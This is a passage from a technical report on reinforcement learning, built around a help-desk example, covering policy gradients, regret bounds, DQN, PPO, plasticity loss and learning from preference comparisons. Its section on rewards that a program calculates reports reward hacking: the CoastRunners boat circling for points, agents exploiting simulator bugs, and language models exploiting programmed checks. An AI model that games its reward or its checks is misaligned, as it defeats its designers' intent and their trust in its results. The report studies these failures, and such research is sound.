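Without the first condition, an update for one customer also changes the values for others, and the argument no longer applies. The second condition rules out the greedy rule, which can get stuck on the worse reply here too. The third rules out a constant step, which leaves the entries fluctuating with the most recent customers, and steps that shrink too fast, which can stop the entries from reaching the right values.

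The theorem puts no limit on how long convergence takes. If the help desk sends only B and uses a step of 1/n for the nth customer contact, an entry that starts at 0 needs about 530 contacts on average to get halfway to 5, and about five billion to get nine tenths of the way. With a step of 1/(1 + 0.1 × n), which satisfies the same conditions, the entry gets nine tenths of the way in 90 contacts. Chen and colleagues note that most early theory concerned the case of unlimited data and gives little guidance on how much data a learner needs.

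### Adjusting the policy directly

Ronald Williams took a different approach in 1992 with REINFORCE, which has no table of values. The policy π has adjustable parameters θ, and after each episode the method makes the actions it took more probable, in proportion to the reward that followed:

θ ← θ + α × sum over t of G_t × ∇ ln π(a_t | s_t).

G_t is the sum of the rewards from decision t onwards, and ∇ is the derivative with respect to θ. Suppose the help desk sends B with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and otherwise sends A. At the starting value θ = 0, p is 50%, and the derivative of the log probability is 0.5 for B and −0.5 for A. In an episode of three contacts, the help desk sends B, B and A, and the first and third leave the customer satisfied. The sums of rewards from each contact onwards are therefore 2, 1 and 1. Multiplying each by its derivative and adding the results gives 1 + 0.5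 − 0.5 = 1. With α = 0.1, θ rises to 0.1 and p to 52.5%.

REINFORCE doesn't need the transition probabilities either. The probability of an episode is a product of the policy's probabilities and the environment's. Its logarithm is a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the derivative because they don't depend on θ. The updates are noisy because G_t depends on chance outcomes at every later contact. Subtracting a baseline from G_t, such as the average return, can reduce the noise without changing the average update.

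The policy gradient theorem, which Sutton, McAllester, Singh and Mansour presented in 1999, gives the quantity that such methods estimate:

derivative of the expected return = sum over s of d(s) × (sum over a of [derivative of π(a | s)] × Q^π(s, a)).

Here d(s) is the expected discounted number of visits to state s, and Q^π(s, a) is the value of taking action a and then following the current policy. In the earlier example, the customer leaves after A and the discount factor is 0.9. If the help desk sends B half the time, a customer's value is 1, so the value of sending B is 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 and the value of sending A is 0.6. The expected discounted number of contacts is 1/(1 − 0.45) ≈ 1.82. The derivative with respect to p, the probability of sending B, is 1.82 × (1.4 − 0.6) ≈ 1.45, so sending B more often increases the customer's value. If the learner used immediate rewards in place of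 Q^π, the difference would be −0.1 and it would send A more often.

Sending B more often also changes how long customers stay, but the formula has no derivative of d(s), so a learner can estimate every term by following its current policy. The theorem holds for any policy with suitable derivatives, including a neural network. In general, following the gradient leads only to a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves.

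| Method | Must know the transition probabilities? | Data it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Value iteration | Yes, all of them | None |
| Q-learning | No | Single steps, from any policy that keeps trying every action |
| REINFORCE | No | Whole episodes from the present policy |

### What states and horizons cost

According to Chen and colleagues, the best achievable worst-case regret relative to the best policy is of order √(S × A × H³ × K), ignoring logarithmic factors, for K episodes with S states, A actions and a horizon of H. The corresponding order for a bandit with T rounds was √(A × T).

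Take 100,000 customers with 12 contacts each, two replies and ten states, perhaps ten degrees of annoyance. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the MDP formula gives about 58,800, and the bandit formula gives about 1,550 for the same 1.2 million replies. The ratio, about 38, is H × √S. Part of the cost comes from having to learn the consequences of each reply separately in each state, and part from early mistakes that affect every later contact. (The formula also lets the transition probabilities differ from one contact to the next. If they are the same throughout, H³ becomes H².)

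UCB-VI, an algorithm from 2017, extends the idea of UCB1 to MDPs. It estimates the transition probabilities from counts and adds an uncertainty bonus to each value in the Bellman equation. An action can then get a high value because it leads to a state the learner has seldom visited. A bandit learner doesn't need this because it can try any arm in any round. In an MDP such as a help desk, however, the learner can't find out how to treat a customer on the fifth complaint until some customer has complained four times.

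The regret bound proven for UCB-VI matches the optimal order only once K exceeds roughly S³ × A × H³, or 3.5 million customers in the example. Chen and colleagues leave open whether the algorithm needs that many customers or the proof is too loose. A later algorithm, MVP, matches the optimal order for any number of customers. It re-estimates a transition only when the number of visits reaches a power of two. Both algorithms are model-based. Standard versions of Q-learning, which is model-free, need more than the optimal amount of data in some settings.

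Even a regret bound of the optimal order gives no useful guarantee when the table is large. The formula falls below the worst possible regret, H × K, only when there are more than S × A × H customers. With ten states, that threshold is 240 customers. If the help desk describes each customer by twenty yes-or-no facts, there are about a million states and the threshold is about 25 million customers. Larger problems therefore require generalising across similar states, as LinUCB does across similar customers. Neural networks later replaced tables for this purpose.

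### When the learner cannot see the state

All these bounds assume that the learner observes the state. Karl Johan Åström studied partially observable MDPs (POMDPs), which drop this assumption, in 1965. A POMDP adds a set of observations and the probability O(o | s′, a) of observing o after action a leads to state s′. The observations generally lack the Markov property, even though the state still has it.

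Suppose reply B at the help desk repairs the fault only 80% of the time, and the software can't tell whether it worked. Customers write every month whether or not the fault is fixed, and B earns 0.5 a month either way. Reply A earns 0.6 a month and loses nobody if the fault is fixed, but drives the customer away if it isn't. The software only ever observes another message, so a policy based on the latest observation has to treat every month alike. The best such policy always sends B and is worth 5.

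A policy with memory does better. Given everything the help desk has done and observed, the probability that the fault is still there starts at 1 and falls to 0.2, 0.04 and 0.008 after one, two and three replies B. The best policy sends B three times and then always A, for a value of 5.70. Such probabilities make up the belief state, which a learner updates by Bayes' rule. The belief state has the Markov property, so the Bellman equation applies to it. However, there are infinitely many possible beliefs, and computing them requires the transition and observation probabilities. Using the whole history as the state avoids the need for these probabilities, but with two replies and two reactions there are almost 17 million possible histories after 12 contacts.

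Q-learning loses its guarantee when its table lists observations instead of states. The entry for A then averages over customers with and without the fault, in proportions that depend on earlier replies. After the software has sent mostly B for a while, few customers have the fault and A looks safe. The software starts sending A to new customers as well, they leave, and the entry is wrong again. REINFORCE is less affected because its derivation didn't use the Markov property. It still estimates the right gradient for a policy based on observations, but it can't find the policy that switches after three replies unless the policy's input includes some record of the past.

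### Whether a reward can express every goal

So far this report has taken the reward as given. Richard Sutton's 2004 reward hypothesis is that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward, received over time. If this is true, a designer can give a learner any goal by choosing the right reward.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) tests the hypothesis for Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. It considers three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of the sequences of states and actions that policies produce. For each, it proves that some tasks can't be expressed by any Markov reward.

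One of their examples translates easily to the help desk. Morning and evening shifts alternate, whatever the replies. The company wants to compare the replies, so one shift should always send A and the other always B, and it doesn't matter which. Write AB for "A in the morning, B in the evening". Since the replies don't affect the shifts, the value of a policy is a morning part plus an evening part, and for any Markov reward

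value(AB) + value(BA) = value(AA) + value(BB).

So AB and BA cannot both be worth more than AA and BB. Discounting changes the weight of each shift but not the equation.

Abel and colleagues found such tasks in nearly every setting they tested, typically small environments with four states and three actions. In each setting, they drew random sets of acceptable policies and checked whether a Markov reward could express each set. The share of sets that no Markov reward could express rose as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also gave a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists.

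The help desk can get around the result by adding the previous shift's reply to the state and giving a reward of 1 for sending the other reply. The company could also use more than one reward. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) treats a policy as acceptable if each of several rewards reaches a minimum. With a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted number of replies B is 0 for AA, about 4.7 for AB, 5.3 for BA and 10 for BB, so requiring it to lie between 2 and 8 accepts only AB and BA. Miura proved that this is possible for any set of deterministic policies, as long as no acceptable policy behaves exactly like an unacceptable one. However, a help desk that tosses a coin for every reply has an expected discounted count of 5, so it also meets the requirement. No choice of rewards and minimums can exclude it while accepting both AB and BA, because its expected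 counts are the average of theirs.

### The axioms behind a reward

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, asked which goals do have a Markov reward. They treat a goal as a preference between histories, or between lotteries over histories, and show that a reward exists exactly when the preference satisfies five axioms. The first four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms for rational choice:

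1. Completeness: of any two lotteries, one is better or they are equally good.
2. Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
3. Independence: if X is better than Y, a coin toss between X and Z is better than one between Y and Z.
4. Continuity: if Y lies between X and Z, some lottery between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
5. Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference between their values by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that step.

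The first four give every history a numerical value. One could then define a step's reward as the change in value it brings, but this reward may depend on the entire past. The fifth makes the value of a history equal to the reward for its first step plus the discounted value of the rest. The discount can vary from step to step, so the theorem also covers tasks that end and tasks without discounting.

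The company's preferences over the two shifts violate the fifth axiom. After A in the morning, it prefers B in the evening, and after B it prefers A. A factor between 0 and 1 can shrink a preference between two evenings but can't reverse it. Miura instead describes such tasks as violations of independence. The two accounts are compatible, because tossing a coin between AB and BA gives the same expected number of each reply in each shift as tossing one between AA and BB. Someone who looks only at those numbers has to treat the two lotteries as equal, which conflicts with independence, while someone who looks at whole histories can tell them apart.

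Several of the axioms are disputed. Completeness fails if some values, such as justice and mercy, can't be compared, and Robert Aumann developed a version of the theory without it in 1962. Psychologists, notably Kahneman and Tversky, have documented many ways in which people's choices violate the axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is different from the behaviour of someone pursuing it, and that their result requires only that the goal can be stated rationally. This reply is fair for a designer who can state the goal, but it is little help to one who has to infer the goal from people's choices.

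A limit on average spending is harder to dismiss, since companies often set such limits. Suppose the help desk should satisfy as many customers as possible while spending at most €10 per customer on average. Plan X satisfies 60% at a cost of €10, and plan Y satisfies 90% at €15, which exceeds the budget, so the company has to prefer X. Plan Z satisfies 30% and costs nothing. If the company uses Z half the time, combining it with X satisfies 45% at €5, and combining it with Y satisfies 60% at €7.50. Both combinations are within the budget, so the company now prefers the one with Y, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and conclude that such objectives do not always fit their definition of a goal. The company could satisfy the axioms by subtracting a penalty from the reward for every euro spent, but it would then have to decide how many satisfied customers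 a euro is worth, which it doesn't have to do when it sets a budget.

Risk aversion causes a different problem, because it can make the best choice depend on a reward already received, which violates the fifth axiom. Suppose the first reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the learner then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1, and the objective is the average total reward minus a multiple of the variance of that total. Always choosing 1 gives an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1, which is better if the multiple is above 2. Bowling and colleagues address this by including the first reward in the state.

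The hypothesis therefore holds for goals that satisfy the axioms, but not for goals in general. Adding information to the state can make it hold for some of the other goals, but this increases the number of states, and the regret bound grows with the square root of that number. In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways of stating objectives, including Markov rewards, temporal logic formulas and "reward machines", which give the reward a small memory. They found none that was both among the most expressive and straightforward to optimise with current techniques, and they suspect that the most expressive ones are intractable to optimise in general.

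## 2013 to 2020: deep reinforcement learning in games and simulators

A neural network can estimate values for far more states than a table could list. It calculates the values from a description of the state, using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Because all states share the weights, learning from one customer also changes the values for similar customers, including some the software has no data on. The proof that Q-learning converges therefore no longer applies.

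Researchers trained such networks anyway, mostly in games and simulators, and relied on conditions that hold there:

- They could restart the simulator at will, sometimes from any saved position.
- Millions of trials cost only computing time.
- A program calculated the reward, usually from the game's score.
- The last few screens contained nearly everything the learner needed to know about the state.

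A help desk has almost none of these advantages. It can't return a customer to an earlier state to try a different reply, and at 10,000 complaints a month it would need 83 years to collect 10 million.

### How DQN works

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to play seven Atari games from the picture on the screen and the score. A table was out of the question. The input consists of four images of 84 × 84 pixels, and even if each pixel were only black or white, the number of possible inputs would have about 8,500 digits. Their deep Q-network, or DQN, repeats these steps:

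1. The network receives the last four screens, reduced to small grey images, and outputs a value for each possible action.
2. The software takes the action with the highest value or, with probability ε, a random one. Over the first million frames, ε falls from 1 to 0.1.
3. The software stores the screens, the action, the reward and the screens that followed in a memory that holds the latest million frames.
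4. It draws 32 stored steps at random and calculates a target for each: the reward plus γ times the network's highest value for the following screens, or the reward alone if the game ended.
5. It adjusts the weights slightly to bring the network's values for the stored actions closer to their targets.

The target is the one from Watkins's Q-learning. The memory, called a replay buffer, addresses a problem that tables don't have. Standard methods for training networks assume independent examples, but successive screens of a game are almost identical. A network that learned only from the latest screens would keep adjusting all its values to the current stretch of play. Its policy also determines which examples come next. If moving left looks best, the examples come mostly from the left side of the screen, and if the preference then switches to the right, the examples shift too. Mnih and colleagues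 warn that such feedback can trap the network in a poor solution or make its values diverge. Drawing randomly from the buffer mixes old and new situations and lets the network learn from each step many times. According to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, switching replay off severely reduced DQN's performance.

Replay assumes that the environment stays the same over time, which is true of a game cartridge but may not be true of a help desk. With replay, the network also learns from actions that older versions of the policy chose.

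In 2015, Mnih and his co-authors added a second technique, the target network. When the software raises its value for this month's customer, the shared weights also raise its value for next month's customer, which is part of the target, so the target rises too. DQN therefore calculates the targets with a separate copy of the network, which it updates only occasionally.

Stacking four screens deals with hidden state, since one screen shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. In theory, Mnih and colleagues treat the whole sequence of screens and actions as the state, but the network receives only the last four screens. This works if nothing older matters. At the help desk where one repair in five fails, the last three replies would be enough to follow the best policy, which is to send A if all three are B or at least one is A. If the only clue to the fault were in a message from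 last year, a short window would not include it.

DQN also clips rewards during training, counting every positive reward as 1 and every negative one as −1, so that the same step size works for games with very different scores. This changes the problem the learner solves. Suppose reply A brings in a €5 order from half of the customers, and reply B brings in a €500 order from one in ten. A earns €2.50 per customer on average and B earns €50, but after clipping, A's average reward is 0.5 and B's is 0.1, so the learner prefers A. Mnih and colleagues acknowledged that clipping could hurt performance because the learner can't distinguish large rewards from small ones.

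DQN used the same design and settings for all seven games. It scored higher than every earlier method on six and higher than an expert human player on three. Training took 10 million frames per game, or about 46 hours of play at 60 frames a second.

### Why the values can diverge

DQN combines function approximation (estimating values with shared weights), bootstrapping (using its own estimates in the targets) and off-policy learning (learning from actions that a different policy chose). Sutton and Barto call this combination the deadly triad because it can make the value estimates grow without limit.

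*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) explains it with an example from 1997 that fits the help desk. Suppose no reply ever earns anything, so every true value is 0. The software has a single weight, w, and estimates the value of a new customer as w and of an old customer as 2w. New customers become old after a month and then stay for years. With a discount factor of 0.9, the target for a new customer is 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w, which is further from 0 than the current estimate. With a step size of 0.1, each update for a new customer multiplies w by 1.08, so 100 such updates multiply it by about 2,200.

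Updates for old customers correct this. Their target is also 1.8w, but their estimate is 2w, so each update shrinks w by 4%. If the software learns from customers in the proportions they occur, it makes many such updates for every new customer, and w falls to 0. If it draws new and old customers equally often, w grows. The growth would also stop if each type of customer had its own entry in a table, or if the software waited for the actual return, which is 0, instead of using an estimate. A target network only slows the growth, because w can still rise by up to 80% between one copy and the next.

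According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, the problem arises because bootstrapping methods don't generally minimise any fixed objective. In ordinary training, a step that increases the error is in the wrong direction, but here the update also changes the target used to measure the error.

DQN learned to play many games despite combining all three ingredients, so van Hasselt and colleagues measured how often it diverges in practice. They trained 336 variants of DQN on each of 57 Atari games, three times each, for about 20 million frames per run. That is roughly 600 years of play at normal speed, which no one could collect outside a simulator. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, true values must lie between −100 and 100, since 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. They counted a run as diverging "softly" if any estimate fell outside that range.

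No run diverged without limit, but 61% of the runs with plain Q-learning, which has no target network, diverged softly. The share depended on each part of the triad:

| Change to plain Q-learning | Runs with impossible values |
|---|---|
| Bootstrapping after ten steps instead of one | from 94% down to 21% |
| Larger instead of small networks | from 53% up to 67% |
| Replay that strongly favours steps with large errors, instead of uniform replay | from 52% up to 77% |

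Bootstrapping after ten steps means adding up ten observed rewards before using an estimate. Van Hasselt and colleagues had expected larger networks to behave more like tables, so the result for network size surprised them. The larger networks still played better.

Part of the trouble comes from taking the highest of several uncertain estimates. Suppose both replies are worth 0.5 and each estimate is independently and equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low. The higher estimate is 0.6 three times in four, so it averages 0.55, and bootstrapping passes the excess on to earlier states. Double Q-learning reduces this bias by choosing the action with one network and taking its value from another. In the version that takes the value from the target network, only about 10% of the runs diverged softly.

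In many runs, the estimates rose above a million and then came back below 100. With a second adjustable weight, the estimates in the small example also grow at first and then settle at 0. Impossible values usually accompanied poor play, but in some runs the values were around 1,000 and play was still reasonably good, probably because the actions remained in roughly the right order. The setting with the best scores even used plain Q-learning, with ten-step bootstrapping, a large network and uniform replay. The runs were too short to show which variant would be best after longer training.

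Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019) tried to predict when the instability occurs. In *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, they worked out approximately when a deep Q-learning update shrinks the largest error in the value estimates, as a sweep of value iteration does. They used the result to build an algorithm that learned to control simulated robots stably without a target network.

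### PPO and the size of a policy update

Policy gradient methods such as REINFORCE need fresh data from the current policy after every update. Reusing the same data for several updates would require less data collection, but Schulman, Wolski and colleagues report in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) that this often leads to "destructively large policy updates". The data come from the old policy, so they become less useful for estimating the new policy's results as the two policies diverge. A bad update also makes the next batch of data worse, because the worse policy collects it.

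Proximal policy optimization (PPO) limits how much the policy can gain from a single batch. For each recorded action, let ρ be its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Let  be its estimated advantage, meaning how much better it is than the policy's average in that state. PPO maximises the average of

min(ρ × Â, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Â),

where the clip function replaces values of ρ outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε by the nearest end of the range. (This ε has nothing to do with random exploration.)

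Suppose the help desk sends A and B half the time each, B has an advantage of 0.4 and A of −0.4, and ε is 0.2. Without clipping, the objective keeps rising until the help desk always sends B, but clipping stops the rise once the probability of B reaches 60%. Raising it further can improve the objective only after the software collects new data. The minimum matters when an earlier step has moved the policy the wrong way. If that step cut the probability of B to 30%, ρ for B is 0.6 and the minimum selects the unclipped term, so raising the probability again still improves the objective.

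Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs of a million steps on each. They scaled the scores for each task so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1.

| Objective | Average score |
|---|---|
| No clipping or penalty | −0.39 |
| Clipping with ε = 0.1 | 0.76 |
| Clipping with ε = 0.2 | 0.82 |
| Clipping with ε = 0.3 | 0.70 |
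| Best KL penalty | 0.74 |

The first score is negative because training without a limit made the policy much worse than random on one task, a running robot called half cheetah. The KL penalty in this comparison measures the distance from the policy just before the update, not from a fixed reference policy as in RLHF.

PPO's lead on Atari was less clear. It had the highest average score over all of training in 30 of 49 games, but over the last 100 episodes ACER, an algorithm that uses replay, led in 28 games and PPO in 19. PPO later became a common choice for fine-tuning language models.

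### Different results from the same program

Small differences in such tables mean little, because the same program can give very different results when run with a different random seed. The seed is the number that determines the program's random draws, including the network's initial weights and the exploratory actions. Henderson and colleagues (2017) found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* that seeds, settings and even the choice of code library could make published results hard to reproduce.

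*How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) recounts the best-known demonstration by Henderson and colleagues, who ran one algorithm ten times with identical settings and split the runs into two groups of five. The two average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. There are 126 such splits, so some will show a large difference by chance. But a reader comparing five runs of a new method with five of an old one can't tell whether the difference is due to chance, and none of the papers Henderson and colleagues reviewed used more than five seeds. The gain from clipping in PPO is too large to dismiss as chance, but the difference between PPO's scores of 0.74 and 0.76 could easily be chance.

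### Networks that stop learning

Researchers have since identified another difficulty, loss of plasticity, in which a network may become worse at learning anything new after its training data and targets have changed many times. Both change as its policy improves, even if the game stays the same. A help desk's network could learn well for a year and then fail to adapt when customers began to expect instant refunds, even with plenty of new data. A table with a constant step size would adapt as quickly as it did at the start.

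One proposed explanation is that the weights grow. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes evidence that growing weights reduce the effective step size. If the weights become ten times as large, an update of the same size changes them by only a tenth as much in proportion. Raising the effective step size again can restore some of the ability to learn. A more drastic remedy is to reset networks to random weights and retrain them. Some methods keep several networks and reset one at a time, so the agent can still act sensibly using the others.

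The causes of plasticity loss remain in dispute. *AltNet* (2025), which proposes a method based on resets, states that the precise cause is unknown. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) claims to have identified two causal mechanisms and proposes reweighting the training samples as a remedy. Yet *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, October 2026) still describes the mechanisms as not clearly identified. It finds that plasticity loss in PPO depends significantly on how widely the policy spreads its actions, so exploration and the ability to keep learning are connected.

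The older instability also persists. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, presents the deadly triad as a cause of divergence and cites an example in which on-policy learning diverges too. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Bordne and Biedenkapp trained an off-policy algorithm on three simulated control tasks and added noise to its observations and actions. Methods that preserve plasticity helped on the two harder tasks, and helped more as the observations became noisier. In the most difficult settings, however, unstable bootstrapping did more damage than the gradual loss of plasticity.

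### Rewards that random play never finds

All of these methods can learn from reward only after the agent has received some. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the first reward is a key. To get it, the player must climb down a ladder, jump onto a pole and then a platform, climb down another ladder, jump over an enemy and climb a third ladder (*Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning*, 2017). Random actions earn a reward about once in half a million steps, according to *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018). Van Hasselt and colleagues' best DQN variant averaged 1 point in this game, or 0.0% of the human level.

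The difficulty of finding a reward by chance grows exponentially with the number of actions required. If a customer became satisfied only after ten B replies in a row, a help desk that chose randomly between A and B would succeed with one customer in 1,024. If twenty were needed, it would succeed with about one in a million. Mostly taking the best-looking action doesn't help, because all actions look equally worthless until the first reward.

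Bonuses for reaching unfamiliar states can help an agent explore. UCB-VI calculates them from visit counts, but counts are useless when the input is images, because almost every state is new. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) instead trains a network to predict the output of another network, whose random weights never change. The prediction error is small for screens like those the agent has often encountered and large for new ones, and the agent receives this error as an extra reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, the best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. Even an agent trained only on the bonus found more than half.

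Other methods avoided the problem by resetting the simulator. *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (Hosu and Rebedea, 2016) started episodes from positions that human players had reached, so the learner could begin close to a reward. *Go-Explore* (2019) needed no human player. Its first phase stores the situations it has reached, restores the simulator to one of them and explores from there. Its second phase trains a network to repeat the best action sequences despite random disturbances in the game. Go-Explore's average score was 43,763, compared with about 11,500 for the best methods based on bonuses. Its average rose to 666,474 when the researchers supplied some simple knowledge about the game.

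These scores were an advance on the game, but they are little evidence of how well an agent would perform where it cannot return to a saved state. Training with resets can also reward the wrong skill. Mnih and colleagues mention earlier programs that practised on exactly repeatable games and learned to exploit flaws in the games' design.

### Rewards that a program calculates

A learner can also earn a high reward without doing what its designers wanted. The best-known case is a boat in the racing game CoastRunners, described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress in the race. The researchers had assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race quickly, but their agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and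 went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

The same can happen if the help desk's reward is 1 for each closed ticket. Reply A closes the ticket, but the customer opens a new one next month for the same fault, so one wrong tariff can produce twelve rewards a year, while reply B produces only one. Better learning makes this worse, because a bandit learner would score both replies equally, while a learner that correctly predicts later rewards would choose A.

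Pan and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether more capable agents generally exploit such errors more. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated environments and varied the agents' network size, training time, range of actions and quality of observations. With five of the nine rewards, more capable agents earned more of the coded reward but did worse on the measure the designers intended. In four cases the change was sudden, so tests on a slightly weaker agent would have given little warning. In a traffic simulation, for instance, the coded reward was the cars' average speed, but the designers wanted short journeys. Some agents learned to keep a car from merging onto the motorway so that the traffic already there could move fast. In the Atari game Riverraid, agents exploited a bug in the simulator.

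Even the program that reads the score can be wrong. *First return, then explore* (2020), the follow-up to Go-Explore, reports that the score counter in Montezuma's Revenge resets to zero after a million points, which the Atari software recorded as a reward of minus one million. No earlier agent had played well enough to reveal the error. One version of the new agent also learned to sacrifice lives to get past obstacles, since losing a life didn't reduce the score. It often reached the last room with no lives left, where another bug kept it from moving to the next level.

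The boat's targets were meant to guide players along the course, and rewarding such intermediate steps is a common way to make a sparse reward easier to learn from. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that even a small reward for an intermediate goal can have severe effects. In its main example, reaching the final goal earns a large reward, but the learner must then spend a long time in a state that earns almost nothing. Staying at the intermediate goal gives a higher average reward, so the best policy for the flawed reward never reaches the final goal. The problem persists in language models. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists programmed checks among the rewards that models learn to exploit.

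OpenAI suggested having the agent learn from human demonstrations instead of a coded score, or having people evaluate its behaviour during training. OpenAI's researchers thought a very small amount of such feedback might have stopped the boat from going round in circles.

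## 2009 to 2017: learning from comparisons instead of rewards

Many researchers asked people to compare two results of a learner's behaviour instead of giving each result a score that the learner could use as its reward. One reason was that many tasks have no score that a program could calculate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. A person can recognise a well-scrambled egg, but it is unclear how to calculate its quality from the robot's sensors.

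The other reason was that people often compare more reliably than they score. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, gave each of seven tasks to 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Some of the participants estimated each quantity as a number, and the others saw the same questions in pairs and picked the item with the larger answer. Shah and colleagues then turned the numbers into comparisons and counted how many were wrong. Five of the tasks had known answers:

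| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Median time comparing | Median time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |

People apparently don't compare two items by scoring each one and checking which score is higher. If they did, the comparison and scoring versions of the task should have produced about the same number of errors. Comparisons also avoid differences in how generous raters are, but a comparison provides at most one bit of information, while a score from 0 to 100 can provide several. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend testing both methods on a few items with known answers, and using comparisons only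 if their error rate is low enough.

### Duelling bandits

Search engines were an early application. The number of clicks on a list of results is a poor score for the list, because users tend to click on results near the top whether or not they are relevant. Yue and Joachims (2009), in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, relied on interleaving, in which the software merges the results of two rankings into one list and infers from the clicks which ranking the user prefers, without giving either a score.

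In a duelling bandit problem, the learner picks two arms in each round and observes only which one wins. Suppose the help desk's software drafts two replies to a complaint, A and B, and a rater marks the better one. The help desk can't interleave them because a customer gets only one reply. If raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, A's margin over B is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. The regret for a round is the best arm's margin over the first arm picked plus its margin over the second. If A is the best arm, comparing A with B gives a regret of 0.1, and comparing B with itself gives 0.2. Comparing A with itself gives no regret but provides no information, so the learner should do this only once it is confident that A is better.

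*The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue, Broder and colleagues, presented in 2009 and published in a journal in 2012) studies a fixed set of K arms. It assumes that the outcomes of comparisons are independent, that their probabilities never change, and that the arms have a true order in which a better arm beats a worse one more than half the time. Two further assumptions restrict the win probabilities. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, then A must beat C at least 70% of the time (strong stochastic transitivity) and at most 80% (the stochastic triangle inequality).

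Their algorithm, Interleaved Filter, works by elimination:

1. Pick one arm at random as the candidate.
2. Compare the candidate with each remaining arm in turn, over and over.
3. Drop any arm that is worse than the candidate with high confidence.
4. If an arm is better than the candidate with high confidence, make it the new candidate and drop the old one.
5. When only one arm is left, use it for all remaining rounds.

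After t comparisons of two arms, the algorithm allows for an error of √(ln(T × K²)/t) in the observed share of wins. With two replies and T = 1,000, this error falls below A's margin of 0.1 after about 830 comparisons, so the algorithm spends most of the trial finding out which reply is better. With T = 1,000,000, it needs about 1,520 comparisons.

A version that also drops arms on weaker evidence whenever the candidate changes has an expected regret of order (K/margin) × ln T, where the margin is between the two best arms. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi report that this is the optimal order. UCB1 achieves the same order with numerical rewards, so under these assumptions, replacing rewards with comparisons increases regret by at most a constant factor.

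Yue and Joachims dealt with a continuous range of rankings, which a learner can't test one by one. Their algorithm makes a small random change to the weights of the ranking formula, compares the old ranking with the new one, and moves the weights a little in the direction of the change if the new ranking wins. Regret over T comparisons grows at most like T^(3/4). On artificial problems, the algorithm did about as well as a similar one that observed the exact probability of winning each comparison. They also tested it with simulated users on real search queries from Microsoft.

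### Link functions and the Bradley–Terry model

Yue and Joachims assumed that each ranking has a value that nobody observes, and that the difference between two values determines how often one beats the other. The function that turns the difference into a probability is the link function. It rises from 0 to 1 and equals 1/2 when the values are the same. The most common choice is the logistic function, which gives the Bradley–Terry model, named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952:

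P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two replies. Solving for the difference gives

r_A − r_B = ln(P / (1 − P)).

If raters prefer reply A to reply B 60% of the time, A's reward exceeds B's by ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405. The rewards could be 0.405 and 0, 100.405 and 100, or −4.595 and −5. Adding the same constant to both leaves every predicted choice unchanged, so comparisons alone can't show whether either reply was any good.

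The model also predicts comparisons that nobody has made. Suppose the help desk adds a reply C, which passes the complaint to a human colleague, and raters prefer B to C 70% of the time. B's reward is then ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.847 above C's, so A's reward is 1.253 above C's, and raters should prefer A to C 77.8% of the time. This lies between 70% and 80%, as the two assumptions about margins require. Yue and colleagues note that the Bradley–Terry model always satisfies both assumptions.

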